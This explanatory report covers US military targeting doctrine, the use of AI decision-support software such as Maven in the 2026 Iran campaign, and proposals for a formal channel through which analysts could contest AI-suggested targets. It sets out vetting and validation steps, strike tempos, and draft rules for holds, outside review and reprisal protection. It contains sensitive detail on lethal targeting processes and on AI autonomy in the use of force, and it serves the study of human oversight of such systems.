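# Formal channels for analysts to contest AI-generated military targets

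## How a software suggestion becomes an approved target

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching each one with a weapon or some other means of affecting it. In a large headquarters, intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders divide the work, and most of it happens well before anyone fires. In recent years several militaries, including those of the United States, Israel and Ukraine, have adopted AI decision-support systems for this process. These systems are software that analyses data and suggests targets or priorities to the people who formally decide. They can produce suggestions faster than earlier staffs could, which has led to proposals for a formal channel through which analysts could contest a suggestion they think is wrong or unproven.

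Any such channel would have to fit among existing checks, and the American ones are partly public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out eight steps by which the US armed forces put a target on a list and keep it there. Their *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) places those steps in a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to damage assessment. Both documents predate the spread of targeting software through American headquarters, and commands may tailor some of the steps. They are a good guide to how the process is meant to work, but a weaker one to what happened on a given day in 2026.

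### The nomination and its folder

A nomination is a proposal to put something on a target list, such as a building that an analyst believes is an insurgent group's weapons store. It may start with a person or with software. Under the 2016 standards, a military service, a government agency or a combatant command (a US headquarters that runs operations in one region or of one kind) can send a nomination to the joint force concerned, with photographs, screenshots or diagrams attached. The staff then open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages in a central repository. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* explains that the folder is meant to show, for example, that a building is a weapons cache and not a general store that civilians visit.

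In the documented process, an analyst sees this folder on the screen. It gives the building's identification number, its location, a code for its function and a written description. It also contains a claim about what the building does for the enemy, which the Joint Chiefs call its functional characterisation, and a statement of how striking it should affect the larger system it serves. The sources and the votes that other agencies later cast also belong in the folder.

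Targeting specialists fill the folder in three stages, from a first identification to the exact aim point for a weapon. After the second stage, reviewers in the command check the work independently. They return inadequate work to the nominator with detailed reasons, but if the work passes, the building becomes a candidate target.

### Vetting and validation

Vetting is the check that the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate. The joint force sends the candidate to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which works on maps and satellite imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). Each agency votes on the description of the building within its own discipline. In the 2016 standards it has four votes to choose from:

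- *Concur*: the agency agrees with the characterisation.
- *Concur with comments*: it agrees, but notes minor errors or adds information.
- *Nonconcur*: it disagrees, and must give its reasons.
- *Abstain*: it lacks the expertise or the intelligence to judge, and must say so.

The staff may not record a missing vote as an abstention. They must document their attempts to get the vote and tell the commander, or the officer the commander has delegated validation to, that they did not receive it.

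Agencies normally have ten working days to reply. A command can request expedited vetting, with answers due within 48 hours, but it must give a specific reason, such as an imminent chance to strike. Citing "operational necessity" alone is not enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise sending about 20 candidates per vetting session because the agencies have limited capacity. A command that wants to send more must justify the number.

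The agencies vote on what the building is, not on whether to strike it, and a vote against the description does not bind the commander. In a 2016 document, the Joint Chiefs allowed commanders to skip vetting but advised against it, warning of a significantly higher operational risk. In their 2018 publication, they called vetting optional, recommended it for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use, and argued that vetting every target would take analysts away from those cases.

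Validation is the check that striking the target is lawful and fits the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how a force may use its weapons. Operations staff and lawyers do this work. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and a designated officer decides. The commander is ultimately responsible but can delegate the decision to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. Validation happens twice, when the staff add the target to a planning list and again when they prepare to strike it.

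A target that passes validation goes onto the joint target list if it has no special limits, or onto the restricted target list if it carries a condition. The condition may be as narrow as a ban on one type of munition or as broad as a prohibition on attack. The staff record who imposed each restriction, why, for how long and who may lift it. A candidate that fails validation comes off all the lists for that plan and in some cases goes onto the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals and schools that the law of war protects.

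### Approval, strike and assessment

A validated target may wait a long time before the air, land or sea component of the force nominates it again, this time for attack in a particular period. Planners then work out which weapon would achieve the desired effect and estimate the harm to civilians. If that estimate exceeds a threshold set for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Otherwise a board merges and ranks the components' proposals, and the commander approves, rejects or amends the resulting list. The commander's formal decision therefore covers a whole list of targets, with a folder behind each entry. The approving chain consists of the officers who handle a nomination on its way to the commander.

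After the strike, analysts carry out what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call combat assessment. They estimate the physical damage and loss of function, check whether the munition performed as expected, assess the harm to anything nearby and recommend whether to strike again. Much of this depends on information from earlier phases, including the folder's description of the building's use. A precise hit on a wrongly identified building can therefore be judged a success unless someone rechecks what the building was.

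Old intelligence can also cause errors, so the 2016 standards require each joint force to set a limit on the age of the intelligence supporting a target. Once the intelligence passes that limit, staff must notify the validation authority that the target's validity has expired. A target that comes off a list for this reason should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. Within the limit, staff need to repeat the vetting only if they see a significant change in what the target does.

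### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The weapons store is a deliberate target, meaning one that staff plan for in advance. Deliberate targets are usually fixed, such as buildings. If the group loads the weapons onto a truck and drives away, the truck is a dynamic target, meaning one that the force finds, or that changes, too late for the planned cycle. Officers then have to decide within minutes or hours. The difference depends more on timing than on the object, so a building can become a dynamic target if new intelligence makes it urgent. Some targets are a mixture, because planners can prepare a strike in full and then wait for the target to appear.

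The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out six steps for dynamic targets. Sensors first *find* a possible target. Analysts then *fix* it, by confirming what it is and where it is, and *track* it as it moves. In the step called *target*, operations staff validate it against the law and the commander's guidance, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and obtain a decision. The force then *engages* the target and *assesses* the result. The steps can overlap, and a single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may perform nearly all of them.

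The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigour in dynamic targeting as in deliberate targeting, but accept that the staff may know less about the target before the strike. An expedited vetting period of 48 hours is too long for a truck that will be out of sight in twenty minutes. Outsiders cannot easily establish how commands vet such targets in the time available, because ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the detailed manual that the US services share, has restricted distribution.

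### What the Maven Smart System contributes

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the best-known American AI decision-support system. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes what systems of this type do. They link satellite images, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, social media posts and other data in one continuously updated store, and use it to generate suggestions suited to the user's job. An officer who directs artillery for an army corps, for example, might see likely threats in order of priority, with the friendly units best placed to attack each one. Users can build their own displays and workflows. The software can also draft and send the formatted message that assigns a target to a unit, share the common picture with other headquarters, and pass data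 directly to older systems without anyone retyping it.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. He showed how it identifies potential targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider, according to Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Stanley said that people had previously moved such detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, relayed a Washington Post account of Maven's use against Iran, in which the software suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

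Software can therefore prompt a target's nomination, supply data for its folder, affect its rank and help to transmit the order. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI tools could reduce processes of hours or even days to seconds. His statement leaves open how much of the older work on the folder a person repeats before accepting a suggestion. This matters because in early tests Maven recognised tanks less reliably than human analysts did, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

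The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, according to the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and by early 2026 every combatant command held licences.

The most cited figure for the software's effect comes from the same corps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a team of 20 did targeting work that had required about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison spans nineteen years and sets one corps's team against the staff of a full-scale invasion, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the software. It also mainly concerns artillery and missile fire, which the two researchers consider much simpler to organise than air strikes; planning a day's air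 sorties still takes 72 hours. The figure doesn't measure how often either group was wrong. Still, if the comparison is even roughly right, any objection channel depends on far fewer people to notice mistakes, and each of them has far more targets to look at.

### The tempo of the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. According to Lyngaas, the American part, Operation Epic Fury, used AI more than any earlier conflict had. The figures reported for its pace come from different sources and do not all measure the same thing.

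The usual figure for the first 24 hours is more than 1,000 targets. Vision of Humanity attributes it to US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, so it is a military's claim about its own strikes. Just Security writes that the United States "reportedly selected" that many, ten times what it could process before Maven. But a military can select a target years before striking it. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes US forces as striking over 1,000 targets while working through Central Command's long-standing target list, and the Israeli air force as striking more than 750 others. Many of the first day's targets had presumably been developed, and perhaps vetted, long before the war. If so, the figure measures how fast the force could strike and is weak evidence of how fast people or software were finding new targets.

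General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, went further in 2026, saying that the command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" over a thousand targets every 24 hours, with room for more. Kurilla, who oversaw the system's construction, was describing its capacity.

The second figure has firmer legal standing because it comes from a sworn declaration of June 2026, in which Stanley stated that US forces had used over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the document is authentic. The government submitted it in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok model was by then part of Maven. Dawn's *Musk’s Grok used to plot strikes against Iran, US govt reveals* reports that prosecutors used it to support an argument about AI's importance to military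 operations. Stanley therefore had good reason to stress how much the software had achieved, but he said only that Maven "enabled" the strikes, which could mean anything from proposing a target to formatting the order.

If Stanley's 96 hours were the first four days of the war, the American rate fell sharply after the first day, to somewhat more than 300 targets a day. CSIS also describes a slowdown, which it attributes to a likely wish to save scarce long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. The supply of munitions, rather than of targets, may have limited the pace of that part of the campaign.

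Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compared the two allies' combined figures, as published by their militaries, with those of earlier wars. The London-based monitoring group found that the allies hit more targets per day than were hit in any other campaign of recent decades. WDEF, an American television station, reported that Airwars counted around 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than the US-led coalition hit in its first six months of bombing the Islamic State group. Airwars added up what the two governments claimed, so the total is only as reliable as their announcements.

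The daily average was lower over a longer period. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count from 8 April that put the American total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

None of these numbers shows how many nominations came from software. A bunker that analysts listed years ago and a launcher that Maven flagged the same morning each count as one target. By these figures, an objection channel would have to handle hundreds of targets on an ordinary day of such a war and a thousand or more on its worst day.

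The channel discussed here would add four features to the process. With a logged objection, the target's record would include the analyst's reasons for thinking the nomination wrong or unproven, and someone would have to answer them. An automatic hold would block a strike on the target until the dispute ended. Escalation would send the dispute to an outside person or body that does not report to the officers approving the target. Protection from reprisal would bar superiors from punishing the analyst for objecting, whether through a poor evaluation, a reassignment or the loss of a security clearance.

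## The case that existing targeting checks already allow disagreement

Officials who defend the present system emphasize human control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026, as Lyngaas reports, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Admiral Cooper, whose command ran the Iran campaign, promised that humans would always choose what to shoot. A Pentagon official added that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. In these remarks, none of the three explained what happens when an analyst thinks a target is wrong.

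Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works on AI, gives a fuller account in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He writes that software sorts and ranks information, but its recommendations must still meet rigid criteria. Analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the target and commanders make the final decision. He cites the Army's targeting manual, which gives commanders final authority over both the target and the acceptable level of risk. If this account is right, someone can already say no at every step, and it is reasonable to ask what a further procedure would add.

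### Ways to object that already exist

Doctrine gives this view considerable support. When an intelligence agency votes on a candidate target, it checks nine elements of the folder. Nobody may alter the intelligence during the session, so every agency votes on the same text. The four agencies normally enter their votes directly in the targeting database. If an agency's vote is recorded wrongly and the command does not correct it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell the agency to refer the matter to the Joint Staff's targeting office for a ruling. American procedure thus already provides for review outside the command, although that office rules on whether the record is accurate, not on whether the agency is right about the target.

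An agency may also accept the description of a building but want limits on attacking it. It can ask the command to put the building on the restricted target list, and the Joint Chiefs advise it to repeat the request in its vetting comments so that the officers validating the target will see it. A restriction is the closest thing in current doctrine to a hold, because it can forbid any attack until a named authority lifts it. But commands impose restrictions for operational or political reasons or because of the likely harm nearby, and a restricted building remains a valid military target. A restriction therefore does not address an analyst's doubt that the building is a weapons store at all.

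The Joint Chiefs warn that deliberately attacking a place on the no-strike list, or taking too little care to avoid it, may violate the law of war. A site can lose this protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, for instance by turning a school into a barracks. As a narrower safeguard, a command that wants to nominate a facility marked inactive in the database should first ask the organisation responsible for the record to reassess it, and wait until that organisation has marked it active again.

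Individuals can also challenge a record by sending a "data change request" to the organisation that owns it, if their database account has the right permissions. The organisation then reviews the request. An analyst who learns that a listed depot is now a clinic can contest the entry this way. The timetable is better suited to maintaining a database than to a bombing campaign, because when an organisation proposes to delete an aim point, the owners of the target lists have ten days to remove it.

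The targeting process considers civilians at several other points. According to Popular Science, a target folder without at least minimal notes on collateral damage and on the intelligence a strike would gain or lose is incomplete and should not go to vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also assign the civil-military staff to advise, alongside the lawyers, on protecting civilians and protected sites.

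Software can also provide warnings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a set radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The tool always checks the no-strike list, but that list can be out of date, so users can add other sources such as phone locations or recent photographs. An optional AI component flags possible civilians, and the operator confirms or rejects each detection. The customer chooses the radius, the extra data and the number of checks, so a command in a hurry can make the test light or demanding.

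### Whose disagreement the rules record

Almost all of these procedures let institutions, rather than individual analysts, register disagreement. A *nonconcur* is the position of an agency such as the CIA or the National Security Agency. The agency's experts inform that position, but the standards give an expert outvoted by her colleagues no separate place to record her dissent. The analyst at the command who first handles a suggestion from Maven works for none of the four agencies in that role. A command may invite other agencies or subject-matter experts to vote, but it doesn't need their votes. It can also proceed despite a *nonconcur*, or skip vetting.

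If software builds a nomination from drone video or other data that only the command holds, the agencies may have nothing to check it against, and the folder could come back with several abstentions and very little scrutiny. Volume is also a problem, because at the recommended 20 candidates a session, the Iran campaign's average of roughly 340 targets a day would have required 17 sessions daily. Years of earlier work on the target list presumably made most of those sessions unnecessary, but it would not help with targets that software had found that week.

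Fecteau concedes a weakness in the official account. He thinks the greater danger is groupthink, in which the software's recommendations seem statistically certain and reviewers increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it. If he is right, a nomination could pass every existing check without anyone seriously doubting it. An objection channel would not solve this problem, because a person has to doubt a target before objecting to it.

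### One commander, one decision

The argument from unity of command rests on the military tradition of putting one commander in charge of an operation, so that one person directs it and answers for the result. The Joint Chiefs call targeting a command function and say in their 2018 publication that they do not mean to restrict a commander's authority to organise the force and carry out the mission in the way that best ensures unity of effort. The law of armed conflict also makes commanders responsible for keeping civilian casualties as low as feasible, whatever technology they use.

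An outsider with the power to block or release a target would complicate the commander's accountability. If the outsider released a target and the strike killed civilians, the commander could blame the outsider's decision. If the outsider blocked a strike on a missile launcher that later killed soldiers, nobody in the chain of command would have made the decision that led to their deaths. On this argument, a commander who answers for an outcome must also control the decision that leads to it.

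Authority over American strikes is less unified than this argument suggests. When estimated civilian harm is high, the decision already goes above the commander, and only someone else may be able to lift a restriction. Doctrine still holds the commander responsible. The argument is strong against a hard hold or an outside reviewer whose rulings bind, but much weaker against a logged objection, because a commander who can read and override it keeps the whole decision.

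A written objection might even make responsibility clearer. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. They could answer that more easily if they knew what doubts the commander had seen. Analysts would also want proof that they had objected. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, names them, along with technicians and commanders, among those who must answer for errors that harm civilians.

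### What delay costs

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, is the best-known advocate of the argument from delay. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his planners could not drop a bomb anywhere in the country then without approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command. He said restrictive rules once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar and his associates, and asked how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners of the campaign against the Islamic State group in Syria told him that approving a target could take more than 45 days. Fecteau adds an example from 1991, when Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and moved away before American aircraft could find them.

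These cases show that slow approval can let an enemy escape, but they reveal less about the effects of dissent by analysts. The Afghan delay came from a rule that sent every strike to one general, and Deptula blames the Syrian delay on a rule that put some targets off limits without complete certainty that there would be no collateral damage. Both rules slowed undisputed targets along with doubtful ones. A hold would delay only contested targets, so the total delay would depend on how often people objected and how quickly someone answered.

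Waiting can also be the right choice in combat. Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was flying escort for an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when gunmen opened fire on it from inside a town. The law and the rules of engagement would have allowed him to bomb the buildings. He and his wingman held off because civilians were nearby and the fire was having little effect, and a gunship destroyed the positions 15 minutes later. But Cantwell was a pilot deciding whether to use his own weapons, which an analyst at a headquarters cannot do.

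The argument from delay is strongest for dynamic targets, but existing checks are also weakest there, because a command may press the agencies for answers even sooner than the 48 hours of expedited vetting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that AI was speeding up the finding and fixing of targets in particular. She said commanders still make the final call, but the ability to verify or cross-check the basis for their decisions is eroding. Her figures count targets processed, not strikes, and the published totals for Iran do not separate dynamic from deliberate targets. A vetting process that allows ten working days is less reassuring if a large share of targets are dynamic.

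### Safeguards built for smaller wars

Deptula's second objection is that the safeguards suit a different kind of war. He welcomes software that checks for civilians, but thinks a targeting system designed for counterinsurgency is unlikely to be useful against China. American aircraft in Afghanistan often hunted a man who moved between family homes in an SUV. In a war over Taiwan they would face an invasion fleet, and Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He argues that the commander of China's missile forces would be in a deeply buried headquarters with no civilians around him, so careful searches for nearby families would take time and protect almost nobody.

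He was discussing collateral damage tools, but his point can naturally be extended to an objection channel. If most targets are warships and bunkers, few would give an analyst reason to object on behalf of civilians, and any pause could let the enemy fleet advance.

The Pentagon's own plan for reducing civilian harm, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved in 2022, is meant to suit both counterterrorism and large-scale war. A defence official who spoke anonymously to the magazine made the opposing case more concretely, saying that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course into civilian areas and that relying on speed greatly raises the risk to civilians. One of the first American strikes in the Iran war hit a school beside a naval base in Minab, which also weakens the assumption that fighting a state means fighting away from civilians. Deptula's description would fit a fleet at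 sea in a war with China far better. He has a good case for exempting some classes of target, such as warships under way, from the slower safeguards, but not for exempting every building on a list merely because the enemy is a major power.

The services have meanwhile written more of these safeguards into their rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that a targeting publication reissued on 1 May adds requirements for mitigating civilian harm. But the staff needed to carry out these requirements are less secure. The Trump administration has sought to close the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, and RUSI's researchers describe the offices responsible for reducing civilian harm as gutted.

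### The limits of Directive 3000.09

Officials also point to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, presents that phrase as the American principle in an article on algorithmic targeting.

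The directive is mainly about weapons. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* defines an autonomous weapon system, in standard terms, as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. A torpedo that hunts for ships on its own would qualify. Maven does not qualify when it puts a building on a ranked list for a person to consider, even if that person accepts every suggestion. The boundary is less clear when software passes a target directly to a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

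Pentagon guidelines from 2020 apply a similar standard of appropriate judgement to the use of AI in general, so the standard can also cover decision support. As Lyngaas reports them, neither the guidelines nor the directive specifies how much judgement is appropriate. A rule that preserves the commander's judgement also does little for an analyst who disagrees with the commander. The directive may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it.

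### The unpublished doctrine of April 2026

Reports in the summer of 2026 that American doctrine now foresees AI starting military actions under human supervision originated with a late June Bloomberg News article, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg's reporters had reviewed a revision of the joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revision is unclassified but unpublished, and the latest public edition is from 2018. The revision is almost certainly the new Joint Publication 3-60, since the U.S. Air Force says its own May publication incorporates updates from that manual, including 50 revised definitions.

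The disputed wording comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. It describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. Elsewhere the document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. Asked about it by Bloomberg News, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

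Both accounts can be accurate, because the official was describing the present and the chapter a possible future. When a person has to initiate a strike, an officer with doubts can stop it by withholding approval. If software initiates the strike, the person monitoring it has to intervene to stop it, and an analyst's doubts must reach that person while there is still time to do so.

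## The case for a formal objection channel, and what has been proposed

The case for a formal channel is that an analyst who thinks a target is wrong can always tell a superior, but in a busy headquarters this may have little effect. The superior may be hurried or unpersuaded, nobody has to record the objection, and the strike goes ahead unless someone acts to stop it.

### Why a right to speak may not be enough

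An article on The Cove describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide whether to strike one of seven dynamic targets. A model supplied by an ally has recommended the strike with a stated confidence of 0.94, and an allied intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, has spent sixteen hours studying daily life around the target. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. No standing procedure covers the situation, so the commander improvises, asking the legal officer to say whose standard applies and putting a question to the allied cell. The strike goes well. The author, who writes as someone who has been in such a room, thinks the commander was lucky to invent the right process and that the next commander may not be. The article ends by telling officers that they can say no, but most of its practical advice is about procedures they could prepare beforehand.

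The strike on the school at Minab points to a different weakness. According to Just Security, the latest reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the attack. The Pentagon has not published a completed investigation, and nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, so the account may change. If it is right, one more person free to voice a doubt might have made no difference, because commanders had already bypassed warnings. A rule that kept the building off the strike list until someone had dealt with those warnings might have prevented the strike.

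An analyst with only a right to speak must persuade someone to stop a process that is already under way. A hold instead requires the officers who want the strike to produce evidence or sign an override before they can carry it out. An override also records who signed it and why, so investigators can review the decision later.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that conventional planning has checks and balances because it brings together many people with different expertise. Software may consider the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer. A smaller targeting team also has fewer people who might argue about a target, and a formal channel would restore some of that argument.

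A formal objection channel could also become a formality. An article on The Cove warns that an institution can confirm that an operator followed the procedure without ever asking whether the operator was still thinking clearly. An outside reviewer can't tell from an empty log whether the targets are good or the analysts have stopped checking them.

### Terms for a working channel

Proposals for human control often use only general terms such as "override" and "review". An army would need more exact terms to test an objection channel. The terms below are illustrative, and the deadlines are assumptions, not taken from any military's regulations.

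| | Deliberate target | Dynamic target |
|---|---|---|
| First answer due | 4 hours after the objection | 10 minutes after the objection |
| Type of hold | Hard | Soft |
| If nobody answers | The dispute goes to the outside reviewer and the hold stays | The dispute goes to the officer authorising the strike and the hold stays until that officer decides |
| Outside ruling due | 8 hours after escalation | Within 24 hours, usually after the strike |
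| Who may override | The commander's superior, in writing | The authorising officer, with a recorded reason |

Several of these parts have models in other institutions. The US State Department's Dissent Channel lets diplomats send written disagreement to senior officials and get a reply. Workers on some assembly lines can pull a cord to stop production. Whistleblower laws prohibit retaliation against employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Other parts come from American targeting doctrine, including the vote that must come with reasons and the restriction that only a named authority can lift.

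### The logged objection

Anyone with proper access to a target's folder could file an objection, whatever their rank, including the command's own analysts, its lawyers and an agency expert whose colleagues had outvoted her. The objection would have to be factual: that the evidence does not support the description of the target or is too old, that the folder leaves out civilians or a protected site, or that nobody can trace the software's suggestion back to data a person can check. An analyst could not use the channel to argue that the war is going badly or that another target matters more.

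The entry has to be short, or analysts won't write one on a busy night. The analyst would choose a ground for the objection, explain it in a sentence or two and say what evidence would settle the question. The software could add the time, the target's number, its own version number, its confidence score and the sources behind its suggestion.

An intelligence officer who had not built the target folder would have to answer each objection. The answer would have to address the stated reason, so "noted" would not be enough. Silence would not count as agreement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already forbid staff to record an agency's missing vote as an abstention, and by the same logic an unanswered objection would move up to someone else. The officer could reject an objection but not delete it, and both the objection and the answer would stay in the folder for the people validating the target to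 see.

### The hold

Filing the objection would start the hold automatically. The targeting software would then not add the target to a strike list or send the message assigning it to a unit. The hold would end if the objector withdrew the objection or accepted the answer. For a deliberate target, she would have an hour after the answer to escalate, and whoever relieved her at the end of her shift could take over the dispute.

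The hardest choice is what to do when nobody answers an objection. If an unanswered hold lapses, an officer can defeat it by waiting, but if it never lapses, targets may escape whenever the staff are overwhelmed, and one careless analyst could delay a large part of a campaign. The rules in the table therefore treat buildings and vehicles differently. A building will usually still be there the next day, so the hold on it can outlast a slow reply. A vehicle may be gone by then, so an officer in the approving chain can release the hold quickly, but only after reading the objection and recording a reason.

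Two exceptions seem necessary. A commander should be able to override any hold to stop an imminent attack, provided the reviewer is told within the hour. A hold on a batch of folders could also require a second analyst's signature. An error in shared data, such as a wrongly dated set of images, could affect fifty folders at once, and freezing them all would give one person considerable power. Whether a wartime staff could handle the disputes depends on how often people object and how long each answer takes.

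### The outside reviewer

The reviewer would need the right clearance, the complete folder and enough training to understand it. An officer on shift at another headquarters could do the job, as long as the commander whose target is in dispute has no part in that officer's evaluation or next posting. The objector could ask for a ruling after an unsatisfactory answer, and the approving officers could ask for one if they wanted a second opinion.

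The independent reviewer would decide only whether the evidence supports, in whole or in part, what the folder claims about the target. The commander would still decide whether the target is worth striking. This limit partly answers the argument from unity of command, because the commander would still direct the campaign. But some conflict would remain, because the commander would need a superior's written agreement to strike a deliberate target whose description the reviewer had found unsupported. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the same superior would decide, and the hold would remain until then.

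### Protection from reprisal

The protection would cover anyone who objected in good faith, even if they turned out to be wrong, and colleagues who gave them evidence. If a superior imposed a career penalty on an objector within a year of the objection, the case would go to an investigator outside the command, and the superior would have to show that the penalty had another reason. The investigator would aim to rule within sixty days, and the penalty would not take effect until the ruling, even if it came late. The command could still move someone immediately for an urgent security reason.

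No commander could waive this protection. A person would lose it if the investigator found that they had knowingly filed a false objection. Existing whistleblower law may already provide some of this protection on paper.

### Rules already in force

None of the laws, bills and essays described below contains all four features. The American law closest to the subject is last year's defence policy act, for fiscal 2026. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes five of its AI provisions as especially notable, and none of them gives an analyst a way to contest a target.

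One of them, Section 1533, sets up a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The method is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, meaning operational ones with at least 500 users a year. Maven has thousands of users, far more than the threshold. The team must also create "governance structures" for deploying models, which Congress did not define. These could include an objection procedure, but the team is not required to write one.

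Section 1061 of the same act contains something like a logged override. When the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09, it must tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days and give its reasons in an unclassified notice. The waiver still takes effect, but people outside the department learn of it. The rule covers exemptions for weapon systems, which are rare enough to report one at a time, whereas a large air campaign has too many targets for that.

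Allied policies are similarly general. The Cove reports that Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight" under JSP 936, a defence publication of November 2024, and that NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility. Australia's March 2026 policy requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. An analyst could cite any of these phrases in an objection, but none of them specifies who must answer it or by when.

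Current American policy also supports the opposing argument. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and accepted the risks of imperfect AI as smaller than those of moving too slowly. A Pentagon office that added a hold to its targeting software on its own initiative would have to justify the delay despite that memo, which is one reason to seek a rule from Congress.

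### Senator Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656) in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026. The bill would classify AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that recommends targets, as high-consequence. The Pentagon could not use such a system operationally until an official ranked no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had approved it in writing. The official would first have to ensure that the department had tested the system, documented its known failures and set out when operators must override it. The department would also need logs that could support a later investigation.

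Under Section 4, each application would have an identified decision-maker, or a chain of them, who could see the basis for its significant recommendations as far as technically feasible. They would have the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override the application, and procedures for "elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review".

The Pentagon could use that last clause to create an objection channel, but it could also comply by doing much less. The bill provides the procedures for decision-makers, who may not include the analysts who prepare target folders. It sets no deadline for the further review and would allow the officer who approved the target to conduct it. Read literally, the power to pause applies to use of the software, whereas a hold would stop a strike on one building and let everything else continue. The wording is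 also poorly suited to mistakes the software makes with high confidence. If the software uses an old record that lists a school as a barracks, its output may look neither uncertain nor anomalous. S.4656 contains no protection for the person who raises the problem.

Just Security describes related bills by two other senators, Mark Kelly's to retain records of targeting decisions and Adam Schiff's to name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. But the bills give little guidance on what the records must contain, and they concentrate on the final decision to use force. Errors can enter much earlier, when software helps to develop and nominate the target. An analyst is most likely to notice a mistake at that stage, and the command has the most time to correct it then.

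### The 2027 defence bill

The annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 has a better chance of becoming law than any of these proposals. Its Senate version includes parts of several of them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Armed Services Committee finished its text on 10 June and largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted that language into the base text.

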